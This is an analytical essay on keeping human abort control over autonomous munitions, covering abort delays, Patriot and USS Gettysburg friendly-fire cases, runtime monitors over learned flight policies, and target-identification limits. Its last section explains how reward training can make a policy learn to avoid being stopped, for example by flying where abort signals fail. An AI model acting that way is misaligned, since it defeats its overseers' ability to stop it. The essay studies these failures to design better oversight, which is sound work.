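An abort involves four delays: detection, in which the operator notices the problem; decision, in which the operator chooses to abort; transmission, in which the order travels to the munition; and execution, which lasts until the munition is no longer a danger. Their total must be shorter than the time to effect, which is the time from the first sign of the problem to the harm.

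Suppose a bus drives up to the target. The operator takes 2 seconds to notice it and 3 to decide, the link adds 1 second, and the munition needs 0.5 seconds to act. In those 6.5 seconds, a munition flying at 50 metres a second covers 325 metres. That speed is realistic, since Shephard Media's *AeroVironment raises loitering munition stakes* gives the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, a dash speed of 115 mph, or about 51 metres a second. If the bus appears when the munition is 300 metres away, the abort fails even though the operator reacted properly and every part worked.

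The munition imagined earlier dives at 80 metres a second. Aborting its attack takes 7.1 seconds in total, including 1.1 seconds to pull out, which is equivalent to 568 metres of the dive. The operator can therefore respond in time only to what appears in the first 5.4 seconds of the 12.5-second dive.

The operator also has to be able to see the problem from that distance. Suppose the camera's picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 30 degrees. At 568 metres, a ten-metre bus fills about 21 pixels, which an attentive operator could notice, but a person half a metre across fills only one. The person doesn't reach ten pixels until the munition is 60 metres away, less than a second before impact. Zooming in to 3 degrees makes the person visible in time, but the picture then covers a width of only 30 metres. A bus approaching from the side at 10 metres a second would enter the picture 1.5 seconds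 before reaching the target.

Setting abort rules before the flight may save more time than a faster radio. If the army agrees in advance that any civilian vehicle near the target means an abort, the operator only has to recognise a bus and might decide in 1 second instead of 3. Cutting the link delay from 1 second to 0.2 saves 0.8 seconds.

A requirement also has to cover aborts that take longer than average. If the 6.5-second total is the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the army has to allow 11.2 seconds, or 558 metres, for 99% of aborts to work in time. Real reaction times tend to include more very slow cases than a normal distribution does, so even that may be too little.

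### One operator and several munitions

The 2 seconds for detection apply only if the operator is already looking at the right screen. An operator who checks several munitions in turn, for 2 seconds each, may have just looked away from a screen when the bus appears on it. The operator won't see the bus until they return to that screen, and the table adds this wait to the 6.5 seconds.

| Munitions per operator | Average time to abort | Distance at 50 m/s | Longest time to abort | Distance at 50 m/s |
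|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 seconds | 325 metres | 6.5 seconds | 325 metres |
| 4 | 8.8 seconds | 438 metres | 12.5 seconds | 625 metres |
| 10 | 14.6 seconds | 730 metres | 24.5 seconds | 1,225 metres |
| 20 | 24.6 seconds | 1,228 metres | 44.5 seconds | 2,225 metres |

These figures assume one problem at a time, but munitions with the same neural network may make the same mistake at once. Suppose ten of them start 12.5-second dives at the same moment, each towards a bus. The operator needs 5 seconds to notice each dive and decide whether to abort it, and each order then takes 2.1 seconds to cross the link and for the munition to pull out. The operator can save only two buses, because the third order would take effect 17.1 seconds after the dives began.

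One command that stops all ten would work within 7.1 seconds, but it would also stop any valid attacks among them. The army could also start the dives at least 5 seconds apart so that one operator can deal with each in turn, although this gives the defenders more time to react. An alarm could direct the operator to the right screen, but if it relies on the network's confidence, it will not sound when the network labels a bus as a truck with high confidence.

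### What fielded missiles can do after launch

Operators can already break off or change an attack with some conventional weapons, and the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile gives them the most time to do so. According to the Naval Air Systems Command's *Tomahawk*, the Block IV version entered the fleet in 2004 with a two-way satellite link, which controllers can use to send the missile to any of 15 stored alternative targets or to new coordinates. The missile can also circle while they decide, and its manufacturer, RTX, claims in *Modern, mature, powerful* that it can do so for hours.

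Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* describes a Navy test in which a missile photographed the damage below, sent the picture to fleet headquarters and circled while awaiting instructions. The test was meant to show that controllers at several headquarters could redirect multiple missiles at once.

RTX gives the missile's range as 1,000 miles (about 1,600 km). At an assumed 240 metres a second, that flight takes nearly two hours. The missile flies 72 km during an abort that takes five minutes, and for most of the flight it has more than that left to go. Neither NAVAIR nor RTX mentions a command that destroys or disarms the missile, or gives the latest moment at which a redirection still works. A commander who wants no attack could send the missile to an empty place, so it would make sense to store one among the 15 alternatives.

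Storm Shadow, a British and French cruise missile, makes its final approach without an operator. Nobody can redirect it after launch, according to UK Defence Journal. Its infrared seeker compares the target with a stored picture, according to *Storm Shadow/SCALP* (2019), a data sheet from its manufacturer, MBDA. The missile repeats the comparison during its dive, using sharper images, according to a 2005 British defence ministry bulletin hosted by BiP Solutions. If it can't find the target, it diverts to a crash point chosen to avoid harming bystanders, UK Defence Journal reports.

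Neither the data sheet nor the bulletin mentions the diversion or how poor a match must be to trigger it. The rule is a form of stopping by default, and it doesn't need time for a person to detect a problem or decide what to do. But it tests only whether the target is there, so a bunker would still match if a bus were parked beside it.

Switchblade munitions rely on the operator to abort an attack. Their manufacturer, AeroVironment, lists a patented "wave-off" feature and "recommit capability" on its data sheet for the Switchblade 600. An operator who sees non-combatants near the target can abort at any time and then attack the same target or another one, according to ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020). The company kept both features in the newer models it announced in ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025).

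Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* says the feature can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact". None of these descriptions gives the number of seconds or the share of late wave-offs that succeed. The phrase also seems to describe the last moment the munition can respond to an order. If that moment were 3 seconds before impact and an operator needed 5 seconds to notice the bus and decide, the bus would have to be in view at least 8 seconds before impact.

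### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system whose computers classify what its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the crew can also abort a missile in flight. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

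A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time, when a battery tracked it. The battery crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft a signal that a working identification friend or foe (IFF) unit would have answered, but got no reply. The battery crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

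The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its aircrew did not know about. The battery computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, covering missiles from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not covered false alarms enough.

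The crew had a minute to stop, more than nine times the 6.5 seconds in the first example, but saw no reason to. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry found that the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting is dangerous if the target really is a missile, and US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

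Commanders then tried to add a second check by leaving Patriot batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

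The second look failed because one order both prepared the launchers and gave permission to fire. A weapon that needs permission to attack should have a go order that only gives that permission, and its display should show whether the next command will release a weapon.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the launch crew had fired at what the system first identified as a ballistic missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the official investigation also found violations of standard launch procedures, though its public summary gave no details. Even so, an in-flight abort was of little use to operators who still believed the display.

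The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged the missile defence a substantial success. But it found that the largely automatic protocol and the operators' training to trust the software were better suited to heavy missile attacks than to this war, in which Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The board recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

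Those figures show why even an accurate system can mislead its crew. Patriot wrongly engaged friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 flights, or about once in 20,000. But because there were only nine real missiles, those two made up 18% of its eleven engagements. By the formula given earlier, stopping by default does less harm when a wrong engagement is more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. The choice isn't obvious when commanders fear that the missiles carry chemical weapons.

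### Why a person on watch may react late

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, considers this over-reliance a major contributor to the Patriot shootdowns. Long periods of successful operation encourage over-reliance, because an operator who has never seen the system make a mistake has little reason to keep checking.

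Operators' attention also fades during long, uneventful shifts. After the shootdowns, an Army general asked how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who had reviewed the research on automation in 1992, reports considerable evidence that people who only monitor a system are slower to detect an abnormal situation and take longer to regain control, because they first have to work out what the system has been doing.

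This evidence is stronger on whether operators slow down than on how much. If a tired operator needs 6 seconds to notice a problem instead of 2, the total in the first example rises to 10.5 seconds, or 525 metres. A buyer should measure the delay late in a shift, with ordinary crews who don't know that a fault is coming.

Training helps, but it may not be enough. After 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot crews to question the system's classifications. But according to Hawley, the Army didn't lengthen the training much, and similar incidents still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

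Warning people that something is wrong doesn't guarantee a quick decision either. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook US Navy jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea for enemy missiles and fired two missiles at them. One hit a jet after its aircrew ejected. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about two minutes.

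Here people, not software, chose to fire, but they relied on equipment that they wrongly believed was working. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch didn't know the ship's IFF system had failed, and that others ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The Navy also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that crew members didn't challenge the mistake firmly enough (U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025)). According to Task & Purpose, the investigation found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the ship from firing on the second jet.

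Probably no one aborted the second missile in flight. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the missile deactivated before impact. But the jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out and felt their aircraft shake as it passed one or two plane lengths behind them, which sounds more like a narrow miss.

### Whether limits can replace a live veto

Hawley argues that it may be unreasonable to expect people to reliably supervise a complex automated system. US air defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody has clearly defined this requirement, and developers may treat it as met when there is little more than "a warm body" at the console. On this view, calling a weapon operator-supervised has less effect on what it hits than on who gets blamed.

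The argument is hard to answer for very fast engagements. Suppose a ship's gun opens fire on a missile that is 2 km away and approaching at 300 metres a second. The missile arrives in 6.7 seconds, so a 6.5-second abort would leave only about 0.2 seconds. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who supervise too closely.

People can exercise their judgement before the engagement by limiting where, when and against what the weapon may fire. A ship's captain, for example, can allow a gun to fire only at fast objects heading for the ship. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, concludes that the Pentagon's current Directive 3000.09 rules out autonomous weapons without bounds on time and geography. A weapon that can't complete its engagement within those bounds has to stop or ask the operator again.

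Suppose buses enter the imagined munition's search area 12 times an hour, and its network mistakes 1% of them for targets. During a six-hour flight, 72 buses enter the area, and the munition has a 52% chance of attacking at least one if nobody intervenes. If it is allowed to attack only during a ten-minute window, two buses enter in that time, and the chance falls to 2%. But if the network mistakes 20% of buses for targets in an unfamiliar region, the chance is 36% even with the ten-minute window.

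Time and area limits are easier to enforce than a limit on target type. A clock can close the ten-minute window, and a navigation receiver can check the boundary as long as nobody jams or fakes its signals. But if a neural network identifies targets from camera images, a rule that permits only military trucks depends on the same network that may mislabel the bus. Speed, size on radar or heat could provide a separate check, though this works better for identifying missiles over open sea than vehicles in a town.

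Limits also can't account for events that nobody foresaw. A ceasefire may begin three minutes into the ten-minute window, or refugees may take a road that was empty when the commander approved the attack. In these cases, an operator may still have minutes to stop the munition. For the last few seconds of a dive, the army should assume that nobody will intervene in time, and rely on the limits or on an automatic monitor.

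## Placing a rule-based monitor over a learned policy

An onboard computer can stop a munition faster than an operator can, and without a radio link, but it needs a rule for when to stop. Engineers can write rules for position, speed or time, and other people can check them before the flight. But nobody can write a reliable rule for telling a bus from a truck in a camera image, which is why an army would use a neural network for that job. A monitor can therefore keep a learned policy inside an approved area much more reliably than it can keep the policy from attacking the wrong vehicle there.

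### Rockets that end their own flight

An autonomous flight termination system, like the one on Starship, ends a flight when the vehicle breaks preset rules. NASA flew an early version on a two-stage sounding rocket at White Sands Missile Range on 5 April 2006. The system had two satellite navigation sensors and two independently programmed processors, each with its own rules. NASA wanted faster termination decisions, less tracking equipment and the option to launch from places without range safety infrastructure. Such systems are now standard in US space launches, according to Marzolf (2025).

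The simplest rule is a boundary on a map, but a rocket's position is a poor guide to where its wreckage will land. The system needs the predicted impact point, which is where the rocket would come down if its thrust stopped now. Ignoring air and the curve of the earth, a rocket that is 50 km up, climbing at 500 metres a second and travelling at 1,000 metres a second horizontally, would fall for about 164 seconds and land about 164 km away. If the predicted impact point approaches a town, the flight has to end while the rocket is still far away.

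The same applies to the munition imagined earlier, on a smaller scale. If its motor stops and its fins jam while it is flying level at 40 metres a second, 500 metres above the ground, it lands about 400 metres ahead, so a rule that ends its flight has to act at least that far from the nearest village.

The Range Commanders Council lets the exact rules vary by case but requires some in every system. The flight must end if the vehicle is too far off course to accomplish its mission, as when a rocket can no longer reach orbit. It must also end if the vehicle flies so erratically that it might damage the termination equipment. A tumbling rocket, for example, is recognizable because its predicted impact point stops moving.

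All these rules depend on knowing where the vehicle is. The two independent tracking sources that the council requires might be satellite navigation and an inertial unit, which works out position from measured accelerations. Neither may drop out for longer than three seconds. If the vehicle's own guidance shares the inertial unit, the termination system has to check that unit against another source after every critical event in the flight before relying on it again. The council also sets out what happens when the sources fail or disagree:

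| What the tracking sources report | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Both are valid and neither shows a broken rule, even if they disagree | Continue |
| Both are valid and one shows a broken rule | Terminate |
| One has failed, and the other is valid and shows no broken rule | Continue |
| One has failed and the other is unreliable | Terminate |
| Both have failed | Terminate before the vehicle could endanger a protected area |

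Because one source is enough to end the flight, a faulty source that still appears valid can destroy a rocket that is on course. By contrast, the fail-safe described earlier acts only when both receivers have lost their signal. The difference makes sense because a lost signal is often harmless, while a rocket that seems to be heading for a town may leave only seconds to act.

The time left after both sources fail is called the "green time". If a rocket's impact point could reach a town in 12 seconds and termination takes one second, the system must act within 11 seconds of losing its last source.

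Two computers running the same faulty program would fail together, so the council requires that no credible software fault be able to disable both. Builders must follow the council's rules for safety-critical software or an equivalent standard. They can also add a simple separate circuit that ends the flight if the processors stop working. The crew must be able to verify that the computers hold the right software and data for the mission, and to test the whole system as it will fly.

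The builder also has to test the rules in many simulated flights with random variations, to show that they catch real violations and don't trigger on normal flights. Even then, an onboard system may replace the safety officer's radio command only if the range specifically approves this for each mission, vehicle and range.

Ranges automated the decision to destroy a vehicle in flight by turning experienced safety officers' rules into software, rather than training a model to imitate the officers. Tech Briefs describes a module whose rule types follow existing range practice, in which people make the decision. Fixed rules are cruder than good judgement and will sometimes destroy a vehicle that would have recovered. But safety staff can read and debate every rule before launch, and after an accident they can find the one that was wrong. If a learned model failed on one simulated flight in 10,000,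 engineers could retrain it, but they would struggle to show that the new version hadn't become worse on other flights.

### A monitor, a switch and a backup

Destroying an aircraft is wasteful if it only needs to turn round. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a less drastic approach, in which a monitor changes or replaces unsafe commands while the aircraft keeps flying. The simplest form is the Simplex architecture, in which an untrusted primary controller, such as a learned policy, flies the aircraft. A monitor checks each command, and if one is unsafe, a switch hands control to a backup controller simple enough for engineers to verify.

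*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switch as a single formula. The monitor predicts the state the aircraft would reach one time step ahead under the policy's command. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, it passes the backup's command.

A state belongs to the safe set only if the backup, starting from there, can keep the aircraft from ever breaking a rule. The safe set is therefore smaller than the set of states in which the aircraft is currently breaking no rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

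Because "ever" sets no time limit, the backup has to end in a state the vehicle can maintain. A multirotor drone can hover and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle. A munition can do neither once its fuel runs out, so its backup also needs a final step, such as making the fuze safe and coming down on empty ground.

The monitor's guarantee doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can retrain a policy without verifying the monitor again, and a more complicated policy doesn't make the monitor harder to verify. But Hobbs and colleagues warn against using a monitor as a substitute for confidence in the primary controller. If a policy kept flying at the boundary, the monitor would have to turn it away throughout the mission, and the backup could fail each time.

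A designer also has to decide when the monitor returns control to the policy. An unlatched monitor does so as soon as the aircraft is safe again, while a latched one waits until a set condition is met. If a munition's policy has picked a target outside the approved area, an unlatched monitor will repeatedly turn the munition away and return control to the policy until the fuel runs out. A latched monitor could keep the munition circling until the operator cancels the target, which seems better for a weapon.

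### How far ahead the monitor has to act

For example, a monitor might have to stop a multirotor drone flying at 50 metres a second straight towards a line it must not cross. The drone can brake at 5 m/s², and braking starts half a second after the monitor's decision. The drone travels 50 × 0.5 = 25 metres during the delay and 50² ÷ (2 × 5) = 250 metres while braking, so the monitor must act at least 275 metres before the line.

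In general, the switching condition is *d ≤ v × t + v² / (2b)*, where *d* is the distance to the line, *v* the speed towards it, *t* the delay and *b* the braking deceleration. Halving the speed reduces the switching distance to 75 metres.

A real monitor needs some margin. If it checks the condition ten times a second, the drone can fly another 5 metres between checks. If the reported position may also be wrong by 20 metres, the total comes to 300 metres. The monitor's guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the drone, and an error in that model has a larger effect. If the drone carries a heavier load than planned and can brake at only 4 m/s², a monitor set to 275 metres lets it cross the line at 22 metres a second and stop 62 metres beyond.

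A fixed-wing munition has to turn instead of braking. The imagined munition cruises at 40 metres a second and, when banked at 45 degrees, turns with a radius of 163 metres. With the half-second delay, it must start turning 183 metres before the line. A tailwind of 10 metres a second raises this to about 257 metres, because the wind carries the munition towards the line throughout the turn.

### Barrier functions

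A Simplex switch does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely, whereas a barrier function lets the monitor limit the policy gradually. The function, *h(x)*, is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. If we ignore the delay, the drone's barrier function is *h = d − v² / (2b)*, the distance that would remain between the drone and the line if it braked to a stop now.

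The monitor accepts only commands that satisfy this inequality:

*∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α h(x)*

For the drone, the state *x* is its distance from the line and its speed, and the command *u* is an acceleration. The term *f(x)* describes how the state changes without a command, and *g(x)* describes how strongly the command affects each part of the state. The gradient *∇h(x)* describes how quickly *h* changes with each part of the state, so the left side is the rate at which the safety margin grows or shrinks. The designer chooses the positive constant *α*, which sets how quickly the margin may shrink.

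On the edge of the safe set, *h* is zero, and the inequality prevents it from falling further. Hobbs and colleagues explain that, under certain technical conditions, this constraint is necessary and sufficient for a vehicle to stay in the set, a result known as Nagumo's theorem. Further inside the set, the inequality restricts the policy less.

For the drone, the inequality works out as *u ≤ b × (αh / v − 1)*. With *α* at 0.2 per second and the drone still flying at 50 metres a second, it gives these limits:

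| Distance to the line | Safety margin *h* | Commands the monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 metres | 250 metres | Hold speed or brake |
| 400 metres | 150 metres | Brake at 2 m/s² or more |
| 300 metres | 50 metres | Brake at 4 m/s² or more |
| 250 metres | 0 | Brake at the full 5 m/s² |

A monitor with a larger *α* intervenes later and more sharply. With *α* at 1 per second, the drone could hold its speed until it was 300 metres from the line.

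If the policy's command breaks the inequality, the monitor usually substitutes the closest command that satisfies it. Finding that command takes computing power at every step. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists this computation and chattering (rapid switching back and forth) as drawbacks of barrier filters. It recommends the Simplex design for vehicles that have little computing power and need quick responses. Cheap munitions are such vehicles, and the plain switch in Simplex is also easier for a safety office to review.

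### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force already relies on this type of monitor to protect fighter pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, reacted quickly and ordered the student three times to recover, but the student couldn't carry out the order. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

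Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a slightly lower count. It attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those, or nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths.

The design requirements listed by Air Combat Command include preventing collisions and activating only when necessary. These goals conflict because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. A monitor that acts early leaves more room for error but also interrupts pilots who were about to pull up anyway, which engineers call a nuisance activation. The count of aircraft saved doesn't include nuisance activations. In an invented example, a system that made one real save in 100,000 flight hours and one nuisance activation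 in 500 would interrupt pilots 200 times for every rescue, and many would want to switch it off. A buyer should ask for the real rates of both saves and nuisance activations.

A munition can't use the same rule, because it attacks by diving into the ground. Its monitor would have to block every dive except one towards an approved point, with a current go order. If the learned policy could put the munition into "attack mode" by itself, the monitor would allow the dives it should stop. Ordinary code should therefore enable the exception, and only after authenticating the go order.

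### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 on which the Air Force Test Pilot School tests experimental flight controls. In late 2022 the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began letting learned policies fly it. In September 2023 one of these policies flew mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16.

DVIDS, a US military news service, reports that the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision, too little time for a pilot to notice and correct a mistake.

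The aircraft's main protection was its "safety trips", which engineers proved in the late 1990s, before the learned policies existed. The trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, they disconnect the experimental controller, steady the aircraft and hand it to a safety pilot, according to The Air Current. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip, things still seem to be going wrong for a moment and then slowly improve. With this protection, the school rated every flight "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16.

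The policies needed outside limits because training had rewarded them for winning, and some of what they learned might have broken a real aircraft. They had learned to fight in billions of simulated engagements, where they consistently beat human pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that those simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, and the developers added them before the live flights.

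The safety pilots could also disconnect the AI, and Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because even if no pilot had intervened in any of the 21 flights, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. For an aircraft without a pilot, the number of automatic trips would be more informative than the number of times a person took over.

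The trips also made the work faster. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could change a policy using data from one flight and fly the new version within hours. The engineers did not have to prove each new version safe on its own, because the limits around it stayed the same.

A project can use more than one monitor. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a planned formation flight in which a neural network flies one of two aircraft. A monitor designed for the experiment prevents collisions, the safety trips act as a second monitor, and a safety pilot watches both. The plan also keeps extra space between the aircraft so the pilot has time to recover if the software fails.

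Barrier functions have also been used on the X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports five flights in September 2024 in which a monitor blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup that made a level 180-degree turn. The backup's share of the command is *e* to the power −*βh*, where *h* is the safety margin and *β* sets how early the backup takes over. With *β* at 0.02 per metre, for example, the backup supplies 14% of the command at a margin of 100 metres, 37% at 50 metres and all of it at zero.

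The monitor passed all 14 test points, which covered altitude, a map boundary and the force on the aircraft, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The force still exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded slightly after the monitor's command. Engineers should therefore set the limit somewhat below the point at which damage begins. The monitor's model treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind.

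These flights had a human pilot at the controls. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), put a barrier monitor over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The monitor prevented violations after the researchers had tuned its settings. Flights with a learned policy would be better evidence because, although the source of the commands shouldn't matter in theory, a policy may hold the aircraft against a limit for minutes or issue sudden commands that no pilot would.

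### Monitors for uncrewed combat aircraft

Uncrewed combat aircraft are developing quickly. In November, Stassis (2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*) reported that several had flown together using Shield AI's Hivemind software and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. In December, another, the YFQ-42, launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

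The X-62A is still being used to test monitors that such aircraft could use. In April 2026 a learned policy flew it through 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, steering by live infrared data, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. In a parallel programme, the school tested improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* says the programme succeeded in reducing technical risk, but neither article reports how often the rules intervened or whether any failed.

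Another set of X-62A flights used a different type of monitor. According to The Aviationist (2026), a learned policy practised evading missiles while algorithms assessed how closely its behaviour in the air matched its behaviour in simulation. A growing mismatch could be a sign that the policy has met conditions it did not train for, even while the aircraft is within all its limits. It wouldn't show whether the unfamiliar behaviour was dangerous, so it is a better reason to call an operator than to terminate the flight.

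An uncrewed aircraft can't use the X-62A's safety trips unchanged, because they hand control to a pilot. Its backup has to do everything the pilot would do next, including flying home and landing, possibly without a link.

The monitor also has to cover the weapon, because limits on the aircraft's flight don't control a missile it has already fired. Before release, a rule can check that the operator has authorised the shot, that the aircraft is in the permitted area and that no known friendly aircraft is near the missile's path. It can't establish that an unknown aircraft is hostile. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range and that combat beyond visual range is the next step. At those distances, a collision is less likely, and firing a missile at the wrong aircraft becomes the greater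 danger.

### Why "wrong target" is hard to monitor

A monitor can enforce a safe set only if it can measure whether the weapon is inside it. To enforce a geographic boundary, the monitor needs the weapon's position, which a satellite receiver can supply without relying on the policy. To restrict attacks to military vehicles, it needs a way to identify them, and usually the only equipment on a munition that can do this is the camera and its neural network. Even a rule that permits attacks only on trucks, and only at high confidence, would allow an attack on a bus that the network labels a truck with high confidence.

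Hand-written rules for identifying targets can also be wrong, as Patriot's were when it shot down a British Tornado in 2003. But the inquiry could identify the faulty criteria, and it would be much harder to find such a fault in a network's weights.

A second sensor helps if it measures something that separates targets from everything else. Suppose the camera network labels one bus in 100 as a truck, and a heat sensor wrongly accepts one bus in ten. If their errors are independent, only one bus in 1,000 passes both. If the heat sensor also accepts a fifth of the buses that the camera mislabels, for example because they are idling under tarpaulins, the figure rises to one in 500. A radar that measures only size might accept 60% of buses, since many are as large as trucks, so one in 167 would pass both the camera and the radar.

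An approved target list works well for targets that stay in one place. If a commander approves a bunker at a known position, a simple rule can reject any dive aimed more than 20 metres from it, whatever the network reports. The rule would not protect a bus parked beside the bunker. For moving vehicles, a list of positions is out of date within minutes, and a list of permitted types relies on the network to identify them. A list works partly for munitions that home in on radar signals. Ordinary code can compare a signal's frequency and pulse pattern with a list of enemy radars, but an enemy can imitate another radar or place a transmitter beside a school.

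An out-of-distribution detector estimates how much an image differs from the network's training images, and blocks the attack if the difference is too large. It can block an attack on a bus without recognising the bus. How much this helps depends on the detector's error rates and on how often unfamiliar images occur. The following figures are invented to show the calculation.

Suppose the network picks 1,000 targets, 100 of them from unfamiliar images. It is wrong about 20% of those 100 and 1% of the other 900. The detector blocks 80% of the targets from unfamiliar images and mistakenly blocks 5% of those from familiar images, regardless of whether the network is right.

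| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks on unfamiliar images | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong attacks on familiar images | 9 | about 9 |
| Valid attacks blocked | 0 | about 109 |

The detector prevents about 16 wrong attacks and blocks 109 valid ones, so it is worth having if a wrong attack is more than about seven times as bad as a lost valid one. That is easy to argue for a munition used near a town. But the detector does almost nothing about the nine mistakes on familiar images, where a bus in ordinary light looks like a truck. An enemy who paints a decoy to resemble the training images will also get past it. Many detectors are neural networks or use the target network's internal signals, so they may fail on the same images.

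A buyer has to replace the invented rates with rates measured in the region where the weapon will fly, in tests that include decoys and bad weather. A detector that easily separates desert photographs from snowy ones may still miss a local type of bus on a familiar road.

When any of these checks fails, the munition should break off and ask the operator, as it would without a go order. If the link is down, it should not attack. The army can also limit the damage from mistakes that no check detects, because a monitor can count attacks even if it can't tell whether the targets are correct. Suppose 20 munitions share a network that is wrong about one target in five. If they all attack at once, they hit four wrong vehicles on average. If the monitor allows one attack at a time and an operator examines the result before permitting the next, the operator can stop the attacks after the first wrong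 hit. But if each examination takes two minutes, 20 attacks take about 40 minutes, and most of the trucks will have left by then.

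## Training a policy that accepts being stopped

A monitor can override a learned policy, and a separate stop path can disconnect it from the fins. Until one of them acts, the policy determines the munition's route, which affects whether an abort order arrives in time. If the policy has learned to fly behind hills, where the radio link fails, the munition can miss the order even when its receiver works. Training can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it.

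### How reward creates a preference about stops

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy receives a score, called the reward, at each step, and actions that lead to a higher total become more likely. Designers usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100.

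Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 at each step, and future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, giving an expected total of 100. If the policy has a 1% chance of being stopped by an operator at each step, and earns nothing afterwards, the total falls to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. An action that halved the chance of a stop would raise the total to about 67, so training would favour that action even if it reduced the reward at every step by almost a quarter. The policy would then have a "preference" for avoiding stops only in the sense that training had made actions that avoid them more likely.

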